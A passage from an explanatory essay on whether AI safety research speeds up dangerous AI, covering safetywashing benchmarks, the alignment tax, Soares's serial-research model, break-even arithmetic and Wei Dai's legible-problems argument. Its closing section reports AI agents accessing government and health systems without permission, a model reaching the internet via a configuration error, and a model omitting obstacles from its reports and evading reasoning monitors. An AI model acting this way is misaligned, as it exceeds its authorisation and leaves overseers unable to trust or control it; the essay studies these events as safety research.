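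Within a year, other researchers were using the idea to design new models. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, whose central mechanism is called attention. Attention compares every word with every earlier one, so it requires a lot of computation on long texts. Researchers developing H3, an alternative that needs less computation, tested candidate designs on small artificial tasks, including one modelled on induction heads. They found that existing alternatives to attention were poor at recalling and comparing earlier words, and built H3 to correct this. In 2023, the researchers developing Hyena used similar tasks to choose among designs.

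So engineers turned a finding about how models work into a specification for better ones. The finding probably saved them little time, though. They were already looking for designs that needed less compute, for reasons unrelated to safety, and neural-network researchers had been using a closely related memory test, associative recall, since the mid-2010s. Neither H3 nor Hyena displaced the transformer in leading models.

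Nate Soares expects the problem to get worse as researchers understand AI systems better. He argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that if people could see in detail how language models produce their answers, they would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Researchers would have to untangle it to build an AI they could direct, but a tidier system would also reach accurate conclusions faster and more reliably. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment, because it is easier to see that a design is undermining its own performance than to see what goal it ultimately pursues. He likewise thinks AI systems that assist with research will be useful for capabilities long before they can solve alignment.

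The claim is that alignment research will improve capabilities before it solves alignment. Suppose ten years of interpretability research would give complete control over an AI's aims, but the first two years would be enough to double the efficiency of training. Anyone could use the two-year result to build more powerful AI sooner, so the field could run out of time even if it was on course to succeed. Soares concludes that people should stop building more powerful AI and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds. He doesn't think a pause to allow more alignment research would be enough.

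Soares's own account of the field gives a reason to doubt that the effect is large. He says the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably still be to add computing power and data, which reveals little about how the systems work. If so, insights from interpretability are competing with a method that has done very well without them. H3 and Hyena are consistent with this, since they used an insight from interpretability and the field mostly kept scaling transformers. Soares could answer that a mature science would offer much larger gains than one discovery about copying words, but no mature science exists to test this on.

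A commenter on his essay questioned whether alignment can be solved before capabilities advance. The Wright brothers are sometimes cited as having solved steering before they added an engine. According to the commenter, they spent years improving their gliders, found that the published aerodynamic data was wrong and collected their own, and solved the control problem quickly once they had a machine good enough to practise on. If AI is similar, alignment requires some capabilities research first. However, the Wrights could crash a glider and try again, which may not be possible with advanced AI.

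### When safety scores measure capability

A safety benchmark that mostly measures general ability can also turn safety effort towards capabilities without anybody noticing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common such benchmarks are. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score, using the weights that made the models differ most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. They also compared safety scores with the amount of computation used in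 training.

The table gives some of the results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
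| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

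About half of the benchmarks mainly tracked general capability. A company could train a larger model, get higher scores on these benchmarks, and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

Their results on calibration show how easily it happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Suppose that one model is right half the time and always says 50%, while another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.09, because the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared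 with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

*Safetywashing* found that more capable models tend to score higher on many safety tests. It is often cited as evidence that safety research advances capabilities, but it doesn't show that working on those tests makes models more capable. The study bears on a researcher's impact in two narrower ways. Effort spent on a safety property may be wasted if that property improves automatically as models grow. And a researcher under pressure to raise a safety score may end up improving general ability if that is the quickest way to raise it.

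A low correlation with capability also doesn't rule out commercial effects. Resistance to jailbreaks is barely correlated with capability, but a company that was afraid of embarrassment can sell a resistant model more freely. This was the critic's main explanation of why RLHF mattered to ChatGPT.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that safety and capability can diverge when researchers measure them carefully. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from knowledge. They asked each model a neutral factual question to establish its belief, then pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with the accuracy of the neutral answers and −59.9% with honesty under pressure. Models trained with more compute therefore tended to be more accurate but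 less honest, and a test of factual accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest update, covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category. For example, one question in a widely used bias test asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on this test resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. When companies release a new model, this test is often the only bias result they publish.

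Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks judged by a language model resemble one another more than benchmarks on the same subject do. This complicates the 2024 results. Some safety tests may look independent of capability partly because they use a different scoring method.

Research on agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, has had mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ranked about 20 models by their knowledge of academic subjects. On a scale from −1 to +1, knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, the last correlation weakened to −0.16, though they couldn't rule out that the change was due to chance. They also found a strong trade-off between two safety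 tests among seven models, but it disappeared among 18. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 chat models, many of them from the same families, so similar caution applies to their weaker correlations.

Two reviews provide evidence that some safety work adds something that scaling does not, which supports a larger knowledge term in a researcher's impact. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, note preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would have predicted. These findings provide little evidence about how much time is lost if the same work speeds up capabilities.

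### The negative alignment tax

Many people in the field used to assume that an aligned system would cost more to build than an equally capable unaligned one. They called the extra cost the alignment tax, and the best they hoped for was a tax of zero. Some alignment researchers now argue for pursuing a negative tax, through techniques that make a system more capable because they make it better aligned. Companies would adopt such techniques out of self-interest.

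They argue that companies stand to make trillions of dollars from more capable AI, so a safety method that makes a product worse has to overcome that incentive. Their main example of a method that avoids this conflict is RLHF. Every leading lab adopted it, probably because it made models more useful, and it also made their outputs less toxic. They hope to find stronger techniques, perhaps by building systems whose own goals include the interests of others, but they accept that nobody has yet found a method robust enough to justify racing ahead.

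They support this with a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. Respondents generally disagreed that doing alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive. They also generally disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work.

This is weak evidence. As one commenter pointed out, the statements are extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, so someone very worried about speeding up AI could still reject both. The respondents also make their living from this research. The survey does show that a strict taboo on alignment work with capability benefits has little support among the people it would apply to, but it can't show that the benefits exceed the harm.

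The usual comparison, between GPT-4 and the raw model underneath it, has a similar weakness. OpenAI trained GPT-4 both to give useful answers and to refuse dangerous requests. Training it to be useful makes it more valuable, but training it to refuse makes it slightly less valuable to anyone who wants the refused answers. If a company could do the first without the second, the refusal training still carries a positive tax. The same applies to methods that have a model think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the model check for ethical problems as well as whether the plan will work, but checking only whether it will work takes less computation.

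A more basic objection is that the phrase covers two different things. One is how much today's alignment work worsens today's products, which RLHF suggests can be negative. The other is how much harder it is to build a safe AI powerful enough to transform the world than a dangerous one. That difficulty can stay large even if no current technique makes products worse overall. The advocates accept the distinction, but reply that a technique that made the safe system easier to build would be worth having, and that commercial benefits would help it spread.

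### The same fact on both sides

Both camps agree that companies adopted RLHF because it made models more useful. Advocates of the negative tax consider this the best thing that can happen to a safety technique, since a method has to be used to protect anyone. Soares and the critics of RLHF think this usefulness causes the damage. They consider the safety benefit shallow, because the training removes behaviour that people can recognise as bad and may leave the model's underlying aims untouched. Christiano disagrees that RLHF hides the problem, since researchers can still train models without it whenever they want to study the raw behaviour.

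The disagreement depends on whether wider adoption of a technique helps more than the lost time hurts. Suppose a technique adds g percentage points to the chance that alignment succeeds if the company that builds the first dangerous AI uses it. If the technique makes products worse, the company has a 20% chance of adopting it, and timing doesn't change. If it makes products better, the chance of adoption is 90%, but the extra revenue brings dangerous AI forward by two months. If each lost month lowers the chance of success by c points, the first version is worth 0.2g points and the second is worth 0.9g − 2c.

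With g = 2 and c = 0.5, the profitable version raises the chance of success by 0.8 points and the unprofitable one by 0.4. If a lost month instead lowers the chance by a full point (c = 1), the profitable version reduces it by 0.2 points overall. The profitable version is better than the unprofitable one only when c is less than 0.35g. Someone who thinks the safety benefit is mostly cosmetic might set g at 0.5, and the profitable version then does harm even when c is 0.5.

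These numbers are also right only if the technique causes the whole two months. If a company with no interest in safety would have developed the same technique three weeks later, its commercial effect and safety benefit both shrink, though not necessarily equally. A safety researcher who develops it first might persuade companies to adopt a better version, or might publish the failures along with the method. But the only effect might be that companies get a product three weeks earlier.

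## How much alignment progress would make up for lost time?

Alignment research that also speeds up capabilities produces knowledge but leaves less calendar time for alignment. Nate Soares occasionally hears researchers defend such work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most of it does more harm than good, because the field could usually have produced that kind of knowledge quickly later on, but can't recover the lost time.

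### Work that more people cannot hurry

Soares explains this with a deliberately simple model. In it, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into pieces that each take one person five years and can be done in parallel. In principle, 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, if only a tenth of them do the job correctly and only half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people can work on these at once, but each piece needs 25 years of serial time, which is calendar time that adding more people doesn't shorten.

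If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the field can finish with a year to spare. If researchers bring it forward by two years, the field runs out of time a year before it can finish, even if those researchers complete all 900 person-years of parallel work in the process. The parallel work wasn't delaying the field, because a team of 180 people could have started it in year 20 and still finished on time.

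Soares counts research as serial when it depends on finding the right concepts, such as a theory of what minds are or of what it means for a system to optimise for something. He doubts that anyone could have arrived at general relativity, or at Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without several years of rebuilding the ideas. He also thinks fields often form around slightly wrong concepts and have to wait for a new generation to replace those concepts. If alignment has to go through this three times, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it.

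His clearest example of parallel research is studying an existing AI. With good tools for looking inside it, many people could each examine a part. Generally, the closer a project is to observing how current systems behave, the more people can share it. He places much of today's alignment research in between.

Soares wants more theoretical work, even though it can also advance capabilities. He means agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have and pursue goals. He guesses that it will fail but thinks it is worth trying, because it makes progress on the serial part of the problem and a success big enough to boost capabilities would also solve a good part of alignment. He trusts the people who do this research more to keep a dangerous result private, because they aren't competing to break machine-learning records. If a result did leak, most machine-learning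 researchers would be slow to use it because their attention is elsewhere.

Only the first of these reasons comes from the model. The points about secrecy and leaks give reasons to expect little acceleration, but they would also justify exempting an interpretability team that kept its findings private. Soares's own institute has long specialised in this kind of theory, so the exemption favours his colleagues. He does admit that unusual research, though less likely to bring dangerous AI closer, could bring it a lot closer, because nobody else was about to have the same idea. He therefore asks theorists to be careful about publishing too.

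Commenters questioned the division. One noted that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows what the engineers should build.

Another commenter argued that interpretability has serial steps too. Somebody had to work out how to interpret transformers before others could apply the method. Some of these steps may also need better AI. People can mostly understand what larger networks learn from photographs, but not what small networks learn from images of handwritten digits. If a step has to wait for a more capable system, extra years before that system exists don't help with it.

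The distinction between serial and parallel work also applies to capabilities. If building dangerous AI includes steps that must be done in sequence, an alignment project makes it arrive sooner only by shortening those steps. Doing work that a company could have given to more staff would have little effect on the date.

### A break-even rate

In Soares's model, two years decide the outcome and the others have no effect. The opposite assumption is that every year of delay helps about equally. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that an extra year of alignment research lowers existential risk from AI by about one percentage point. This estimate relies on guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that solving alignment would take about 50 years of steady progress.

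At one point a year, a day is worth 1/365, or about 0.0027 points. Take the recruit from the earlier illustration, who adds about 0.003 points by joining a field of 1,000, and treat that as the contribution of a whole career. The recruit breaks even at

0.003 ÷ 0.0027 ≈ 1.1 days.

A researcher therefore does net harm if, over a career, they bring dangerous AI forward by more than about 26 hours. In general, the break-even acceleration in days is 365 × r/v, where r is the number of points the researcher adds and v is the number of points a year's delay adds.

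| Illustration | r | v | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.003 | 1 | 1.1 days |
| Researcher adds a tenth as much | 0.0003 | 1 | 2.6 hours |
| Researcher adds ten times as much | 0.03 | 1 | 11 days |
| Delay worth a tenth as much | 0.003 | 0.1 | 11 days |
| Delay worth five times as much | 0.003 | 5 | 5.3 hours |

The 2022 paper treats an estimate within a factor of ten as good enough, because it compares the risk from AI with other risks, some of which are hundreds of times smaller. That is too imprecise for judging a researcher, because the limit could be anywhere from a few hours to a week and a half.

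However, r and v tend to move together, because a year of delay is valuable mainly for giving the whole field another year to work. If everyone's research were half as useful, r and v would both halve and the limit would still be 1.1 days, so a general doubt about whether alignment research works doesn't change it. The limit depends mostly on how much the researcher contributes compared with the field. Someone who does average work for ten years in a field of 1,000 contributes as much as the whole field does in 3.7 days, which makes up for 3.7 days of lost time. In a field of 10,000, the limit is about nine hours. Delay may also give governments time to prepare, which would raise v but not r and so lower the limit.

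If 1,000 researchers each reached the one-day limit, and their effects added together, they would bring dangerous AI forward by about three years. Nobody in the dispute over RLHF claimed anything close to that, even for ChatGPT as a whole, so most researchers probably stay well below the limit. But a few exceptions could push the average above it. The highest estimate for ChatGPT was 16 weeks. If one newcomer in a hundred had an effect that large and the rest had none, the average loss would be 1.1 days, which would cancel the benefit of all hundred.

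### How uncertainty changes Soares's model

The cliff becomes much less steep if nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should be confident about the date. He forecasts when AI will double the speed of scientific and technological progress and be capable of taking over the world if misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

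A rough, smooth curve through those figures gives about a 33% chance that such AI is more than 25 years away and about a 31% chance that it is more than 27 years away. If alignment needs 25 serial years, losing two of them therefore lowers the chance of finishing by about two percentage points. The 2022 paper used a different method and estimated a similar loss of one point a year.

Uncertainty about the date doesn't help the parallel researcher, though. If serial work is the bottleneck, another parallel researcher adds nothing no matter when AI arrives, and even an hour of acceleration is too much. For someone who gives Soares's model a 50% chance of being right, the parallel researcher's expected contribution falls to 0.0015 points and the limit on acceleration falls to about 13 hours. At 90%, the limit is about three hours. Soares and his opponents could agree on how much a year is worth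 and still disagree about most alignment research, because they disagree about how much it contributes.

### When does work count most?

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out a general theory of when to do such work. The main reason to wait is nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that they chose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers will also know more and have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

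Other work is better done early. Changing a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and skills learned early last for the rest of a career. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast can change a movement's values or cause it to collapse. Ord guessed that such work could be worth ten times as much early on. Early research can also help indirectly by showing whether a risk is real or by making the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

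Ord also listed serial depth, meaning that some projects have many stages that must be done in order. Soares's model is based on this consideration, which was the one Ord felt least certain about. The business examples Ord knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, compared with Soares's 25. Neither had evidence about alignment itself. Soares compared it with the deepest changes in mathematics and physics, while Ord drew on projects whose managers already knew what they were building.

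When Ord was writing, the median date in a survey of experts for roughly human-level AI was 2040, which left 25 years or more to build up a field. With a median of 2038 and a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, researchers now have a clearer view of what they need to work on and less time to recruit successors. Ord still thinks foundational research and training students can be very valuable if AI takes longer.

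Christiano, who expects most useful safety work to come late, has roughly estimated the effect of speeding up AI early. He finds it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because later progress would be slower while investment, chips and staff training caught up. Safety researchers would then lose a year with weak systems and gain half a year with systems close to the dangerous level. The two effects cancel if a year with the later systems is twice as useful as a year with the weak ones.

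Christiano thinks most current safety work is worth less than a tenth of work done close to a catastrophe. Even so, he judged in 2023 that faster AI progress was probably harmful on balance, and had been since around the time of GPT-3. His argument lowers the estimated harm of acceleration but doesn't eliminate it. It also depends on progress slowing later. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts reported that large advances in past technologies did not seem to slow later progress, though the work was unpublished and very preliminary.

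Soares, by contrast, expects the field to have only a handful of years once AI is close to the dangerous level. He thinks even a very large number of new researchers couldn't finish the work that has to be done in sequence in that time.

Those last years could be valuable even if he is wrong about the 25-year pieces. One commenter guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If that period would otherwise last three months, another three months would add 0.5–1 percentage points, or 2–4 points a year. The benefit from a researcher who adds 0.003 points would then be cancelled out if their work shortened the period by 7 to 13 hours. If the period would otherwise last four years, a fifth year would add only 0.16–0.32 points, and it would take a loss of three to seven days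 to cancel out the benefit.

### Would somebody else have found it?

The break-even rate applies to the time actually lost because of a researcher's work, which may be far less than the size of a discovery suggests. If another group would have made the same discovery a month later, the researcher has moved it forward by at most a month.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture warns against assuming that others would soon find the same idea. Few people work at the frontier of machine learning, and what seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the others. Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which it says a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon used for years before it became widely known. Christiano replied that researchers at the labs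 had often discussed the idea, and that it caught on once models were good enough to benefit from it. He thinks the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

Conjecture adds that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. That is right, but the break-even calculation already counts each researcher's share. Conjecture also argues that early accelerations compound, but this is mostly a mistake. Its example is a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year and is worth far more a decade later. But if total investment is $200 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money is 1% of the total both now and in ten years, so investment always reaches a given level 20 days sooner.

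A commenter on the post explained that when progress is exponential, a discovery shortens timelines by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make equal progress. The commenter pointed out that the "small" early push in Conjecture's graph equaled all the progress the field would otherwise make in at least a third of the time left before catastrophe. Compounding would matter more if progress were faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

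The rule doesn't account for a rival who was about to make the same discovery. In that case, the simple exponential model predicts no change in the date of dangerous AI, because once the rival would have caught up, capabilities are no higher than they would have been anyway. In practice, the rival's staff can work on something else, so some acceleration remains. As with RLHF, the same discount applies to the work's contribution to alignment.

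One reply to Conjecture estimated that the harm safety work does by advancing capabilities is 1–10% as large as the work's benefit, and probably nearer 1%. At that rate, the recruit who breaks even at 26 hours would accelerate AI by between 16 minutes and 2.6 hours over a career.

### What a delay costs

The calculation so far counts only the benefits of a year of delay, but other dangers continue while the world waits for aligned AI to help deal with them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's published estimates to compare those dangers with the benefits of delay. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, around a three-hundredth of the risk that a year of delay is supposed to remove.

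New technologies pose a larger risk. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made hazards add up to about 8% over the century, close to the 10% he gives for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year. If a year's delay exposed humanity to all of that risk, its net value would fall from 1 point to 0.92, and the break-even acceleration would rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 days. If half of the 8% fell within the next decade, the net value would be 0.6 points and the break-even acceleration 1.8 days.

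Delay can also increase the risk from AI itself. Computer chips keep getting cheaper, so more groups could afford to build a dangerous system, including small ones with no safety staff. In the paper's view, this would make races between them worse. The paper still lists AI safety research as good across a wide range of scenarios, because it is unlikely to backfire. It does not discuss whether the research might shorten the time available.

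Delay could matter more by changing how good the future is if we avoid an AI takeover. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates its own research and development by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a very early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that the 2035 future is worth 55–90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by 2045.

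If a future where AI arrives in 2035 is worth 100 points, one where it arrives in 2027 is worth 67–77 and one where it arrives in 2045 is worth 53–65. If each has a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover, each year of delay between 2027 and 2035 adds 1.5–2 points of expected value, and each year after that subtracts about as much or slightly more. After 2035, the direct benefit of a year's delay, a one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk, would not make up for this loss. Speeding up AI would then be a benefit of alignment research, at least in worlds where AI arrives late.

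Forethought's estimates don't quite support that conclusion, because they compare worlds where AI arrives at different times rather than measuring the effect of delaying it in one world. If AI takes until 2045, that is probably because it is hard to improve, which would also slow the final stages and give institutions more time to respond. If people instead held back an easier technology until 2045, they would face the extra years of danger before then and might still have a very fast transition.

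## Does solving the visible problems bring unsafe AI into use sooner?

Alignment research can shorten the time available to make AI safe, even if it makes no AI system more capable. If company leaders are holding a system back because they see a fault in it, fixing the fault brings the release forward. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, made this argument in November 2025 and concluded that some successful safety research may do more harm than good.

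### Dai's argument

Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in AI alignment, yet he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he tries to explain why, and concludes that he had really wanted people to work on problems that decision-makers can't see.

He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a blind spot that many people share. His argument has four steps:

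1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Leaders don't wait for illegible problems, because they don't know about them or don't take them seriously.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, some of which may be existential risks.

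It follows that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like capabilities research. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback, and it is more likely to be neglected because researchers and funders tend to miss the same problems as leaders do.

The first step requires only that a legible problem appear solved. A false solution that convinces leaders therefore brings deployment forward as much as a real one, and it leaves the problem unsolved.

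Dai's examples of legible problems include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or announces that it wants to cause human extinction. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, because most readers would misunderstand them or deny that they were real problems. After many requests, he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the dangers that power granted by AI will corrupt people's values and that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it.

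### The same work as a loss and as a gain

Suppose companies will be able to deploy a powerful AI from year 8, and researchers need 10 years to solve a visible problem with it and 9 years to solve a hidden one. If leaders wait until the visible problem is solved, they deploy in year 10, when researchers have solved both. If extra researchers help solve the visible problem in 8 years, leaders deploy in year 8, a year before anyone solves the hidden problem, so adding those researchers makes the outcome worse.

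If leaders instead deploy in year 8 regardless, the same work by the extra researchers helps, because it leaves only the hidden problem unsolved at deployment rather than both. The result therefore depends on the halt assumption, which is that decision-makers will hold back an AI system while they can see unsolved safety problems in it.

Someone unsure about the premise can weigh the two cases. Suppose that either problem, if unsolved at deployment, creates a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that the two together create a 50% chance. If leaders wait, the extra researchers raise the risk from zero to 30%. If leaders don't wait, the researchers lower it from 50% to 30%. With a probability h that leaders wait, the expected change in risk is

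30h − 20(1 − h) = 50h − 20 percentage points.

The work does harm only if h is above 40%. The threshold would be lower if the hidden problem were more dangerous. If the hidden problem were certain to cause a catastrophe on its own, solving the visible one would have no benefit, even if leaders ignored every warning.

### Making hidden problems visible

Dai thinks the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Suppose researchers will solve the visible problem by year 8, but two hidden problems, A and B, will take them until years 12 and 11. Leaders deploy AI in year 8 with both unsolved. If somebody convinces them that A is real, they wait until year 12, and researchers solve B in the meantime. In this case, making A visible is better than solving it by year 8, which would still leave B unsolved at deployment.

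Dai adds that obscure problems are hard to solve directly, and that companies are unlikely to build in a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

Useful work can therefore become harmful once leaders recognise the problem it addresses. If they are waiting for a solution to A before deploying, a team that solves it in 10 years instead of 12 brings deployment forward to year 10, before anyone has solved B. While leaders were unaware of A, the team's work could not have affected the date. Dai wants organisations to change direction when leaders become aware of the problem they are working on, though he expects habit and career interests to keep many of them from doing so.

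However, leaders usually come to understand a problem gradually. One commenter replied that work on a partly legible problem is probably a good way to make it more legible. Another pointed to research on jailbreaks, which supports a more cautious policy if attacks keep getting past defences. On Dai's own premises, then, research on a visible problem brings deployment forward only when it seems to succeed. A study that shows the problem is harder than leaders thought should delay deployment.

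Publicity about one problem can also backfire if that problem is solved. A commenter called interstice suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already following Dai's advice when it turned from research to public outreach. Dai answered that the institute concentrates too much on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over, so a breakthrough in alignment would remove the public's reason to hold AI back while other serious problems remained.

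A discussion with another commenter, Will Petillo, led Dai to a broader remedy. Leaders should learn that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, so deciding based only on the visible ones is very risky. This warning would still apply after researchers solved any particular problem. But a leader who accepted it would also need a way to judge when it was safe to stop waiting, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

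### Do leaders wait?

The commenter who named the halt assumption was sceptical of it, because alignment problems were plainly unsolved in 2025 and powerful people were not moving to stop AI development. xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if leaders had clear evidence of a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third compared AI models with other online software, which companies release early because users will find the faults and the companies can fix them later.

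One person, replying about Carlsmith's job, thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay anything because of a weak model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. On this view, without Carlsmith, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The risk of an AI takeover would be higher, and the future would be less valuable even without a takeover.

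Dai replies to such objections that if some legible problems don't hold up deployment, his argument applies only to the ones that do. This keeps the argument valid, but it then counts against much less research. A researcher can work on a well-known problem without bringing unsafe AI into use sooner if no company would have waited for the solution.

As Dai's first premise predicts, OpenAI's leaders did wait in 2026, though not for long. At the end of September, a day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update to its most advanced model. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. These faults were highly visible because OpenAI's agents had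 already entered US government sites and an Australian health database without permission.

About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest between the two companies for business customers.

The visible problems had not gone away. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. On most alignment tests, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled one, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results compare it with GPT-6, so it may still have been an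 improvement on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards so far. Its leaders seem to have judged that they could manage the remaining faults without solving them, an option left out if the only choices are waiting and not waiting.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

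This closely fits the second step of Dai's argument, since faster repairs would probably have meant an earlier restart. The incident also supports a commenter's objection that a catastrophe could begin during training or testing, before deployment, because the model had reached the internet from inside a research environment. Better containment would reduce that danger, but delaying a product launch would not.

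It is also unclear how thoroughly OpenAI solved the problem. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

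In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had written the halt assumption into company policy, and its removal shows that a leading developer was unwilling to bind itself in advance. Anthropic could still choose to wait, and after the year's security incidents both companies said it would make sense to pace development.

### What if leaders wait for a few weeks?

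The events of 2026 fit a weaker version of the halt assumption, in which leaders wait for weeks and then go ahead. Suppose the leaders in the first example will wait up to 50 days after year 8 for a solution to the visible problem. Without the extra researchers, they deploy 50 days into year 9 with both problems unsolved. If the extra researchers solve the visible problem by the end of year 8, leaders deploy then, with only the hidden problem unsolved.

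The lost 50 days could still matter if nobody knew when the hidden problem would be solved. Suppose the solution is equally likely to come on any day in a ten-year period that includes those 50 days. The chance that it comes during them is then 1.4%. Finding it in time would lower the risk by 20 points, so losing the 50 days raises the expected risk by about 0.3 points, while solving the visible problem lowers it by 20.

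If leaders are willing to wait one year, they deploy in year 9 with the hidden problem solved and the visible one unsolved. The risk is then 30% with or without the extra researchers. The work does harm only if leaders would wait the full two years. Dai's argument therefore holds only if leaders will wait about as long as the hidden problem takes to solve, and no company came near to waiting that long in 2026.

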